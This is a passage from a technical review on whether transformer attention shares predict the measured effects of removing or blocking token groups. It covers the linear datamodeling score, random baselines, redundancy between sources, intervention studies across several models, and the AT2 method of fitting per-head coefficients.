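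### Comparing predicted and measured effects

Two scores measure how well a set of shares predicts the effects of removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use both to evaluate a method that gives each head its own weighting. The top-k drop removes the k groups with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full input) − log p(answer | input without the top k groups).

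A larger drop means that the scores identified groups the answer needed.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The analyst removes random combinations of groups and measures the probability of the answer each time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep each group with probability one half and remove groups by masking them at all layers and heads. The prediction for each combination is the sum of the remaining groups' scores. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measured probabilities, so it is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

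Suppose groups A, B and C have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the analyst tests four combinations:

| Groups kept | Predicted | Measured probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |

The differences in rank are −2, 0, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. With four combinations, the correlation is

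LDS = 1 − (6 × 8) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.2.

The shares are wrong mainly for group A. Adding A to C raises the probability by only 0.10, while adding B to C raises it by 0.35. If the full prompt gives a probability of 0.65, removing A lowers the log-probability by 0.08 (the top-1 drop), while removing C, which has the smallest share, lowers it by 0.77.

An LDS from four combinations is also very uncertain. Eleven of the 24 possible orderings of four results give a score of 0.2 or more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average the score over hundreds of examples.

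With so few groups, the analyst can test every combination (eight for three groups, including the empty one). But the LDS can then be high even when the shares are wrong, because the answer tends to become more likely as more groups remain, whatever their shares. Suppose A, B and C contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the probability, the reverse of their shares. The LDS over all eight combinations is still 0.70. A high score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score for the same shares assigned to the groups in a different order.

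The LDS uses only the order of the predictions, so leaving out the start token and rescaling the other shares doesn't affect it, and neither does replacing probabilities with their logarithms. A high score can be evidence that larger shares go with larger effects, but not that a share of 30% means 30% of the effect.

### Random baselines and unnatural inputs

When words are removed from a prompt, a model's prediction may change because the prompt is damaged rather than because those particular words are missing. To account for this, *ICE*, published in March 2026, keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It then repeats the test with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the explanation's tokens do.

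In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with empty input it is 0.50. The full text raises the probability by 0.28 over empty input and the two words raise it by 0.22, so they preserve 79% of the increase. If 46 of the 50 random pairs preserve less, the win rate is 92%.

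*ICE* removes the other tokens by either deleting them or replacing them with text from other examples. Replacement keeps the input at a normal length, but the new text can contain evidence for a different answer. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about attention, which *ICE* averages over all heads and layers. The Llama model's win rates on sentence pairs, mentioned earlier, were 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rates were 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement. For Qwen2.5-7B on the sentence task, both methods gave about 77%, which is better evidence that attention had found tokens the model used.

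The random baseline also showed that some explanations were worse than chance, which a score without a baseline would not have shown. With deletion on the English tasks, attention did worse than random tokens on average in 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, and gradients did worse in 14.

Attention's win rate also depends on other details of the test. On short film reviews, its win rate in GPT-2 was 60% with deletion but 13% when *ICE* replaced the removed words with a marker for unknown words. Changing the wording of the prompt moved it between 43% and 73%. For German text, it rose from 47% to 67% as the portion of tokens kept grew from 10% to 50%. These results concern sets of single tokens and don't directly apply to groups such as documents, but an analyst who removes a group faces the same choices.

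Soft perturbations are meant to make damaged inputs less extreme by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score, instead of removing a fixed set of words. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (January 2026) showed that this method can reward an explanation just for giving high scores. On film reviews, random scores reached 0.132 on the standard version of the test, while attention reached only 0.052. But the random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 17 for attention, so the model had far more text to work with.

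Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction of the text. They repeated the test for fractions from 5% to 95%. Averaged over five datasets, attention now did better than random scores in both models (0.493 against 0.427, and 0.461 against 0.365). On the companion test, which removes the high-scoring words, attention was roughly level with random scores (0.768 against 0.779, and 0.507 against 0.499). The correction therefore reversed one conclusion but did not establish that attention is faithful. They also took the weights from the last layer only, which may not be where attention is most informative.

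They also describe a way to separate the loss of content from the model's reaction to it. In one version of the test, the model recomputes its attention weights on the altered input. The other version keeps the weights from the original run, so the model can't compensate by giving other words more weight.

Token groups have the same problem with size, because removing a 100-token document changes the input more than removing a 10-token question. One control is to remove the same number of tokens from a similar position elsewhere. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with reasoning steps. It uses an attribution score only to pick candidate steps, then compares the effect of suppressing each one with that of suppressing another step at a matched position. Another check is to calculate the LDS with token counts in place of attention shares. If the counts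 predict the effects equally well, the shares add no information about which groups matter.

### Redundancy and interactions between groups

Suppose a contract and an email in the prompt both state the date of a meeting. The probability of the correct answer is 0.9 with both documents, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. Removing either document alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. Giving each document one score and adding the scores therefore cannot predict the effects of all three removals.

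In real documents, the same fact often appears in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks that test models on long documents with charts and tables. In 19.5% of the test questions from one benchmark and 28% of the questions from the other, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passages marked as evidence. A human review suggested the true figure is closer to a third in both.

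Yuan and colleagues then hid the marked evidence from four models. When a copy existed elsewhere, 76–94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they hid all known copies as well, only 20–53% did. Those correct answers may have come from guesses, from the model's memory or from copies that nobody had found. These figures are based on only 25–32 questions per model, but the difference was large in all four models.

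According to Yuan and colleagues, hiding one passage tests whether the model needs that passage, while hiding every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither shows which copy the model read. A large attention share for the email and a small one for the contract would be some evidence that the model read the email's copy, but removing the email can't confirm this. The analyst could change the date in one copy and see which date the model gives, although the conflicting dates may make the model behave differently.

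The model's memory can also act as a copy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether deletion can separate claims that a model took from a passage from those it already knew. Deleting single passages gave scores between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Deleting all the passages raised the scores only to between 0.62 and 0.75. In Qwen2.5-7B, fitting scores to 64 random combinations of deletions for each claim did no better than guessing, at 0.51.

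Shapley values handle exact copies better than single removals do. They average the change from adding a group over every order in which the groups could be added. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents that produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so each scores 0 by single removal. Their Shapley values are equal and add up to 14, or about 4.7 each. In the meeting example, the contract and the email would each get 0.4. This divides the credit sensibly but doesn't show that neither document is necessary, so it is better to also report the effects of removing them separately and together. An analyst can also add a copy to see how a method treats it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does this and checks whether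 the scores split between the copies or stay with one.

Groups can also be useful only in combination. If one document gives a price in dollars and another gives the exchange rate, removing either one may ruin the answer, and removing both does no further harm. Adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice. Testing pairs reveals such cases, but a method that only adds scores can't represent them. Wei and colleagues doubled the number of deletions in AttriCoT by including pairs of steps, and its score on the school maths problems rose by less than 1%.

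*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal argument for scoring groups of tokens instead of single tokens. It defines the deletion error as the gap between the measured change in output when tokens are removed and the change the scores predict. Suppose an output is 1 if both "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word, or both, lowers it by 1. If the words have separate scores a and b, a perfect prediction would require a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 1, which is impossible. The errors over the three removals add up to at least 1, whatever the scores. A single group containing both words, with a score of 1, gives no error.

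You et al. calculated the smallest possible total error for up to 20 features that all have to be present, and found that it grows roughly exponentially with the number of features, though it is only a conjecture that this continues beyond 20. They also proved that if an output is a sum of m terms, each depending on its own set of features, m groups that match those sets are enough to predict the effect of every removal without error. Groups that don't match the sets can still give errors.

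This only partly supports attention shares for whole groups. The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but not that attention provides them, and the paper uses it to design networks whose predictions are sums of group scores. The paper's groups can overlap, while shares add up to 1 only if every token belongs to exactly one group. Redundancy also requires a negative score, and an attention share can't be negative. In the example of the meeting, the contract and the email each get 0.8, and a third group containing both gets −0.8.

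A score for a whole group is therefore sounder than scores for its individual tokens when the claim is about removing the whole group and the tokens that work together are all inside it. It has no such advantage when tokens interact across the group's boundary, as with the contract and the email. Merging those two into one "documents" group solves the problem if the question is whether the answer depended on the documents at all, but not if the question is which document mattered.

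### A minimum test

A reviewer who reads that a share shows how much a model relied on a group can reasonably ask for the following:

1. The report names the output measure and the scale. It also states whether the claim concerns a direct or total effect, and whether any written reasoning stayed fixed.
2. The test uses at least 100 prompts that the researchers didn't use to choose the heads, layers, groups or cut-offs.
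3. For three groups that the prompt can do without, the researchers measure all eight combinations. They do this once by masking the groups at all layers and once by replacing their text with unrelated text of the same length. The start token and template stay in place.
4. The report gives the average LDS and top-1 drop with intervals calculated over prompts. It compares both with the results for shuffled shares and for token counts.
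5. The report shows the effect of removing each pair of groups next to the sum of their separate effects.

The claim passes if the shares predict the effects better than both baselines, with either kind of removal, and the intervals for the differences exclude zero. If the joint effects differ greatly from the sums, the researchers should merge those groups or limit the claim to prompts without such interactions. The test takes at most 1,600 scoring runs for 100 prompts. To test a claim about a direct effect, the researchers should instead mask the groups only at the answer's query positions, including the last token of the prompt, so that all other positions can still attend to them.

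## What intervention experiments have found

Experiments that record a model's attention and then intervene on the same model have had mixed results. In some, the most heavily attended tokens or layers also had the largest effects, but in others, blocking a heavily attended source changed almost nothing. The most detailed comparison, *Deneb-Vritra*, found both patterns in a single model.

### How Laya reads option names

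Laya is a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. It receives the question, the options and the text in one sequence. Each option has a marker token in front of it, a short name and a one-sentence description, such as "billing: the customer asks about a charge". After 28 layers of 16 attention heads, the model computes a score from the vector at each marker and picks the option with the highest score instead of writing an answer. Laya is an encoder, so its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

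Users put the rule for each option in its description, but Laya often chooses based on the option's name instead. Researchers at Intel tested this by moving every name to the next option's description. On 951 synthetic questions, the released model chose the option with the right name 52.7% of the time and the one with the right description 29.8%. The researchers' fine-tuned version chose the option with the right name 58.8% of the time.

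The main interventions used the fine-tuned version and a sample of 320 questions on which it followed the name 66.9% of the time. An attention knockout in layers 14–17 blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name and the colon after it, which reduced the rate to 16.2%. With the names in their original places, the knockout hardly changed accuracy (90.0%, compared with 90.3% without it), because the marker could still attend to the description.

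The researchers had selected components on questions about departments and topics, and they checked the knockout on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. There the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%, so the effect isn't specific to the questions used for the selection. They also blocked the markers from reading other tokens in the same four layers:

| Tokens that the markers read | Average share of the markers' attention | Name followed after blocking |
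|---|---|---|
| Own name and colon | 8.2% | 16.2% |
| Own description | 3.7% | 86.2% |
| Question | 24.9% | 66.6% |
| Text and closing separator | 23.1% | 67.5% |
| Nothing blocked | – | 66.9% |

The shares are averages over all heads and layers, with the names in their original places. (The name alone had 5.4%.) Most of the remaining attention went to the markers themselves.

The question had three times the attention share of the name and colon, but blocking it made almost no difference. One possible reason is that every option has the same question, so the information the markers get from it may shift all the scores together. The description had the smallest share of the four groups, but blocking it had the second-largest effect. The model then followed the name more often, because the name and description compete.

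The text had little direct effect for a different reason. Even when the researchers stopped the markers from reading the text in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The model can't answer questions about a text without using it, so the text's information must reach the markers through other tokens, probably those of the options. Information took a similar indirect route in the safety-verdict models.

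### The same attention by layer and by head

The researchers also compared attention from the markers to their names with the effect of blocking that attention, using 13 windows of four consecutive layers. Blocking tended to lower the rate more in windows where this attention was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

This correlation is less certain than one from 13 independent points would be, because neighbouring windows share two layers and 28 layers contain only seven windows that don't overlap. Layers 5 and 6 were also a clear exception. They were among the six layers with the most attention to the names, but blocking that attention anywhere in layers 0–7 lowered the rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

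Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to the names and measured effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.11. The head with the most attention to the names, at 74.8%, isn't among the 20 heads whose removal had the largest effects. In 16 of those 20 heads, less than 2.5% of the markers' attention went to the names.

The experiments on layers and heads used different interventions, so their results don't show that attention is informative for layers but not for heads. For the windows of layers, the researchers blocked only the connection from the markers to the names. For the heads, they replaced a head's whole output, at every position, with its average. This also removes whatever the head does elsewhere, such as preparing vectors that later heads use. A head can therefore have a large effect on the shortcut without any attention from the markers to the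 names. Blocking the marker-to-name connection in one head at a time would be a fairer comparison.

Redundancy may also have weakened the correlation. If several heads in a layer read the same name, removing one leaves the others to supply it, so even a head that reads the name strongly will seem unimportant. Removing any one head lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points on 80 questions, which the paper treats as within the noise. Removing the 20 most important heads lowered it only from 75.0% to 65.0% on the other two sets of questions, but blocking the markers' attention to the names in layer 16 alone lowered it by 41.2 points in the full sample.

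A third version of the model shows another limit of attention profiles. During fine-tuning, the researchers replaced or moved the names in some questions so that the model had to use the descriptions. On the 320 questions with swapped names, this version followed the name only 11.2% of the time. Yet its attention to the names varied across layers in almost the same way as the earlier version's, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Blocking the descriptions in layers 14–17 brought the rate back up to 55.9%, so the model was still reading the names, but the descriptions had more influence on its answers. An analyst comparing only the two layer profiles would have had little chance of telling which model followed the names.

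### Large shares with small effects

In *Deneb-Vritra*, the weights are ordinary attention weights over tokens. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied weights over earlier layers. In a standard transformer, every layer adds its output to the residual stream with the same weight. Block Attention Residuals instead gives each attention block and each feed-forward network a softmax-weighted mixture of outputs from earlier parts of the model.

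Javadov sorted the sources into four groups: the original token vectors, the block of layers in progress, the last completed block and all older blocks. The model had 0.6 billion parameters. It read between two and four pairs of names and words, then had to choose the word that belonged to one of the names. It got 54% of 200 questions right, where guessing among the four answers would give 25%. The intervention set a group's weights to zero and rescaled the others. The effects below are the resulting falls in the log-probability of the correct answer:

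| Source | Share, attention blocks | Effect, attention blocks | Share, feed-forward networks | Effect, feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Block in progress | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

The source with the largest share had the second-largest effect, both in the attention blocks and in the feed-forward networks. The last completed block had about 9% of the weight, and Javadov found no detectable effect from removing it. Accuracy was 54.5% without it and 54.0% with it. However, removing it everywhere changed the chosen answer on 9% of the questions, so some gains and losses may have cancelled out in the averages.

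Javadov concludes that shares and effects "dissociate sharply". This is clearly true of their sizes. In the feed-forward networks, the original token vectors had less than half the share of the block in progress but five times its effect. The rankings differ less. In both halves of the table, only the top two of the four sources swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. A random ordering would do at least as well one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the shares rank the sources correctly.

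Part of the mismatch may come from averaging. Nearly all of the original token vectors' effect came from the feed-forward networks in the first third of the layers, but the token vectors' share is an average over all layers. Shares for the early layers alone might have predicted the effects better. The shares also come from the last token of correctly answered questions, whereas Javadov restricted the ablations by source, block type and layer, but not by position.

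Javadov also loaded an ordinary model through the same software. In this model, a fixed formula set the weights and gave the block in progress 84% on average. Removing that source lowered the log-probability by 8.24, while removing any other changed it by 0.02 or less. The source with the largest share therefore also had the largest effect, even though the weights were not learned and contained no information about the input. One such match is poor evidence that a set of weights is informative.

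Dangal and Shakya increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by adding a number between 0.1 and 2.0 to their attention scores in every head and layer of four small language models. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10–30 tokens but got slightly worse at 40–90 tokens, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs.

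These results are weaker evidence against attention than they seem. Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had risen, by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama model, but only for tokens five positions back. The rise may have differed at the longer distances where they report no benefit. It was also smaller than one might expect, since the check used an added value of 2.0, which multiplies the exponentials of the scores by about 7.4 and would raise a share of 0.30 in a single head to 0.76. Either function words already had most of the attention in the heads that dominated the average, or the intervention redirected less attention than intended.

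It is also unclear how much the outcome reflects the model's predictions. Dangal and Shakya report it in percentage points of "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention between near and distant tokens. Their description of this experiment includes no separate measure of prediction quality. If they used that definition of degradation here, the experiment shows only that the added numbers didn't flatten the attention curve.

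They contrast this with another experiment, in which they inserted commas between content words, roughly at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of a later word by 0.007, while random content words inserted at random places lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a comma helps because it gives the model a new position at which to compute something, whereas extra attention only takes more from existing vectors. This is plausible, but the smaller drop may only mean that a comma damages a sentence less than a random word does.

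Their comparison between models gives attention some support, although they present it as the opposite of what attention would predict. At 80 tokens, OPT recalled one name among three distractors 84.0% of the time, and the smaller Llama model did so 58.5% of the time. OPT's attention had also fallen less by that distance, by 82% compared with 90% for Llama, so the model that kept more of its attention recalled the name more often. The evidence against attention is stronger within each model, where recall improved with distance while attention fell. But that evidence is limited too, because increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the names.

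In contrast to the correlation in Laya, the optimised vector that Tarasov and colleagues studied received the most attention in late layers but did its damage in early ones. Knocking out attention in the early layers repaired this damage, but it also stopped the model from reproducing the passage from the vector, which supplies the necessary information in those layers. The same attention was thus essential for one task and harmful for another, while the late layers mattered little for either. An attention share can't show whether the attention helps or harms a task.

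Tarasov and colleagues repeated the knockouts on two smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, with consistent results. The vector had lowered accuracy from 44% to 38% in Pythia and from 54% to 37% in SmolLM2. On a test where the model had to write its answer, their optimised vector reduced accuracy almost to zero while a random one left it nearly unchanged, so the harm came from what the vector contained and not just from adding a vector.

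### Attention between genes

Some transformers take genes as tokens and learn from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Biologists read strong attention between two genes in these models as a sign that one gene regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this interpretation on Geneformer, a model with 316 million parameters.

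The test used experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. Attention between the suppressed gene and the others predicted which genes responded with a score of 0.704, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple correlation between the genes' activity levels scored 0.703. A gene's variance across cells scored 0.881, without using any information about which gene was suppressed. When three such simple properties of each gene were used together, adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004.

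Kendiukhov then ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. Removing the top 20 heads left the score at 0.703, and removing the top 50 left it at 0.701. Neither change was significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

The ablation results are less conclusive than the comparison with variance. Removing random heads lowered the score by only 0.007. The starting score of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation test used that layer, removing anything in later layers could not have changed the result. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward network in layer 15, left the score unchanged.

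The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Removing the heads ranked highest by attention changed the model's own output scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, but it didn't affect the prediction of which genes respond.

### Experiments where attention and effects agree

*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, April 2026) reports one of the clearer cases of agreement, in the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each image token, the researchers took the highest attention between it and any text token in each layer, then averaged these values over the layers. They ranked the image tokens by this average and blocked attention between some of them and the text.

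Blocking the 90% of image tokens with the lowest attention hardly changed performance on any of three tests. Blocking the 10% with the highest attention cut accuracy by more than half on TextVQA, which asks about text in images. Blocking these tokens had less effect on questions about larger objects, probably because more image tokens contain the relevant information.

This shows that attention helped to find the image tokens that the text needed to read directly. Blocking nine times as many low-ranked tokens did far less damage, so the number of blocked tokens can't explain the result. But Liu and colleagues didn't block attention between image tokens. Content from a blocked token could still reach the text through an unblocked one, so the low-ranked tokens may have mattered more than the test suggests. The study also compared only the two ends of the ranking, without a random order as a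 baseline.

Their score uses each token's highest attention weight instead of a sum, and it compares image tokens only with one another, so it isn't an attention share either. The experiment therefore supports using attention to choose among parts of an image, but it doesn't show that an image with twice the total share matters twice as much to the answer.

Liu and colleagues also looked for cases where blocking image tokens helps. They tried several amounts of blocking on each image and counted the answer as correct if any of them produced it. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.6% on photographs of real scenes and from 47.8% to 49.9% on TextVQA. These figures are upper limits because the model had several chances per question. They suggest that some of the attention to the image was harmful, which the size of the total would not reveal.

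In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used much smaller groups. They split text into single characters, fed it to ordinary language models, and treated the characters of each original token as a group. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2 to 9 percentage points on four sets of questions. Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36 points.

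The models seem to reassemble the characters into words. Yang and colleagues compared the vectors at the characters with the model's vectors for whole tokens. In the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the original tokens appeared among the top five matches at some position, depending on the model and the questions. Removing the recovered word's component from these vectors, starting in early layers, lowered accuracy substantially.

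They then blocked attention between characters in the same group, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy fell substantially when the blocking began in an early layer and much less when it began later. Starting earlier also blocks more layers, so this test alone doesn't show that early attention matters more. A separate test does show this, because blocking attention in only the first five layers reduced word recovery in all three models.

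These experiments show that attention within a character group carries information that the model uses. However, Yang and colleagues didn't compare each group's share with the effect of blocking it. Their main results also lack a control that blocks the same number of connections between different words. The study is best seen as support for this way of grouping tokens, since the boundaries match units that the model itself builds.

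### What average attention can predict

The broadest agreement comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. For each head, they averaged the attention from one vocabulary item to another, such as from "was" to "October", across a large collection of text. They call the resulting table a mean field.

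They used these tables to predict the average vector for each of the 1,000 most common tokens, layer by layer. The calculation starts with the model's input vectors. In each layer, it multiplies the average attention by the value vectors, adds the result, and applies the feed-forward network. It never runs the model on any text. They measured the match by cosine similarity after subtracting the overall average vector:

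| Attention used in the calculation | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| How often words occur near each other | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| Same attention from every token | 0.786 | 0.682 |
| Same attention to every token | 0.776 | 0.666 |
| Another token's attention, at random | 0.672 | 0.616 |

Measured attention also did best in Qwen-3-14B, at 0.816, although numerical problems affected several of the alternatives. Even equal attention to every token reached 0.776 in GPT-2, so while measured attention adds information, the model's other weights account for much of the match. The method was less accurate for two Llama models, and Adler and colleagues trace the error to its simplified treatment of the feed-forward networks, not to attention.

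The calculation predicts average vectors, not what a particular answer depends on. It can work for averages even when attention and content vary together across texts, though this variation can introduce error. Suppose a head gives a word a weight of 0.1 in half of all texts, where the word's value is 0, and a weight of 0.5 in the other half, where its value is 10. Multiplying the average weight by the average value gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, but the true average contribution is (0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) / 2 = 2.5. Adler and colleagues found that such differences hardly affected the average vectors but matter for computations that depend on context.

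Researchers tested three Pythia models, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, at 19 stages of training. At positions with one of the 1,000 common tokens, they replaced the output of every head with an estimate from the averages. For about the first hundred training steps, the replacement changed the average log-probability of the next token by only a few thousandths. After that, the difference kept growing.

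Early in training, replacing the heads' outputs with averages did no harm because the heads hadn't yet learned to attend selectively. A head's weights differed by a factor of only about 1.5 between tokens, roughly what random starting values would produce, compared with more than 20 by the end of training. The early match therefore doesn't show that attention weights explain the model's predictions at that stage.

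In finished models, the cost depended on the task. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the next token after the replacement:

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence of random tokens | 9.19 | 14.01 |
| Five examples of a task, then a new case | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without repetition | −0.82 | 2.00 |

Average attention therefore fails most on prompts where the model has to copy a pattern or infer a rule from the context. The replacement also substitutes average value vectors for the real ones, so not all of the effect is due to attention. When Adler and colleagues separated the two contributions in GPT-2, unusual attention made up about four fifths of the deviation on repeated sequences and two thirds on the prompts with examples. But it made up about three quarters on random tokens without repetition,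 where order and context hardly mattered. Unusual attention alone is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is using the context.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the attention values distinguish | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deneb-Vritra* | Windows of layers, for one group | Knockout | Attention tracks the effect |
| *Deneb-Vritra* | Single heads, for one group | Head removal | No relationship |
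| Javadov | Four groups of earlier layers | Masking and rescaling | Sizes differ greatly, rankings less |
| Dangal and Shakya | Function words and other tokens | Higher scores | No consistent benefit |
| Tarasov and colleagues | Layers, for one vector | Knockout | Highest attention where the effect is small |
| Kendiukhov | Single heads | Head removal | Depends on the outcome |
| Liu and colleagues | Single image tokens | Knockout | High-attention tokens matter more |
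| Yang and colleagues | Characters within and between words | Knockout | Connections matter, share sizes untested |
| Adler and colleagues | Pairs of vocabulary items, by head | Replacement with averages | Cheap early in training, costly when context matters |

The level of aggregation alone doesn't explain these differences. Laya suggests that attention becomes more reliable when an analyst adds up heads, but Tarasov and colleagues also compared layers and found the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues found agreement between single image tokens, a much finer level than whole groups.

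What the tokens contain may matter more. The image tokens in LLaVA all represent patches of the same picture, so a difference in attention may often reflect a difference in relevance. Laya's question, names and descriptions have different functions, so equal attention to them needn't have equal effects. The vector that Tarasov and colleagues used was artificial and may have acted as an attention sink. This explanation fits the formula for blocking a group in a single head, where the effect depends on the group's content as well as its attention share. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, for example by also comparing the groups' value vectors.

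The interventions also test different claims. Both comparisons that removed whole heads found little or no relationship on their main outcome, while most of the agreement came from experiments that blocked particular connections. Increasing attention may not help even if a model depends heavily on the information it already receives. To separate the effect of aggregation from that of the intervention, researchers would need to block the same connection in single heads, single layers and groups of layers of one model.

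The results also differ partly because one test is harder. A correlation over 448 heads requires attention to order hundreds of small effects, many of them mostly noise, while comparing the top 10% of image tokens with the bottom 90% only requires it to separate the extremes.

These experiments don't show how model size affects the results. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and some of the smallest had the most unusual designs. Laya is an encoder, Geneformer takes genes as input, and the model with weights over layers is a single trained example of its type. If results from one of these models differ from those of a larger language model, the difference could come from size, design or task.

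The synthetic tasks also limit the comparison. Laya's inputs were short, and Javadov's model only had to look up one of at most four pairs. In such tasks, a few known tokens determine the answer by design, which makes the effects easy to measure. A support assistant whose prompt contains several long documents may find the same fact in more than one place, combine facts, or write down an intermediate result before answering. An analyst can't use the correlation of 0.73 between layers of Laya to estimate the correlation between documents in that prompt.

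None of the nine comparisons tests the most common kind of published figure, which averages attention over all heads and layers to compare groups such as documents and instructions in a general language model. Benchmarks that use average attention as a baseline for attribution come closer, as do studies of how models choose between tools.

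## Fitting the weighting of heads to measured effects

Benchmarks of attribution methods often include a plain average of attention over all heads and layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark, this average did almost as well as methods based on many ablations in some models and very badly in others. Where the average does badly, the attention weights may still contain usable information. The average counts every head equally, so heads whose attention has little to do with the answer can outweigh the few informative ones.

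Suppose a prompt has three sources and the model has two heads. The measured effect is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when we remove a source:

| Source | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Measured effect | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The average ranks source 3 first, although removing that source has the smallest effect. Head 1 alone ranks the sources correctly. We can find this by giving each head a coefficient and choosing the coefficients that best predict the effects. Least squares gives about 3.35 for head 1 and −0.05 for head 2, which ranks source 1 first. The close match is weak evidence by itself, because two coefficients can closely fit many sets of three numbers. A better test is to check whether the same coefficients predict the effects on other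 prompts.

In a single head, blocking a group has an effect of a(m_G − m_R), where a is the group's share and m_G − m_R is the difference in content. The fitted method uses one fixed coefficient per head to represent both that difference and everything later layers do with it. This can work only if the best value for the coefficient is reasonably stable across sources and prompts.

### One coefficient per head

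Cohen-Wang and colleagues published such a method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), in April 2025. It starts from each source's attention share in each head, averaged over the positions that produce the sentence being explained. With θ(l, h) for the coefficient of head h in layer l, a source's score is

score(s) = Σ θ(l, h) · share(l, h, s), summing over all layers and heads.

If all the coefficients are equal, this ranks sources in the same way as the plain average, and training starts from there. It then proceeds as follows:

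1. The model answers 2,000 prompts, and the sentences of its answers serve as targets.
2. For each prompt, the researchers run 32 ablations. Each one masks every source token with probability one half, and they record the probability of the target.
3. AT2 predicts the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens.
4. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients to raise the correlation between the predictions and the measurements within each prompt.

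Before the last step, the researchers convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and suits a linear prediction better. Doubling every coefficient wouldn't change the correlation, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that removing the source lowers the log-probability by 0.3.

The main alternative, used by ContextCite, a 2024 method from some of the same researchers, is to fit a separate surrogate for each prompt, with one coefficient per source instead of one per head. A long prompt can have more sources than ablations. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of attribution in conversations with agents, ran ContextCite with 64 ablations on conversations with a median of 77 sentences. That is too few measurements to determine all the coefficients, so the method set most of them to zero. This does little harm if the response depends on only a few sentences. AT2 avoids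 the problem by pooling its 64,000 ablations to fit a single set of coefficients, which has 1,024 members for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

### How well AT2 predicts removals

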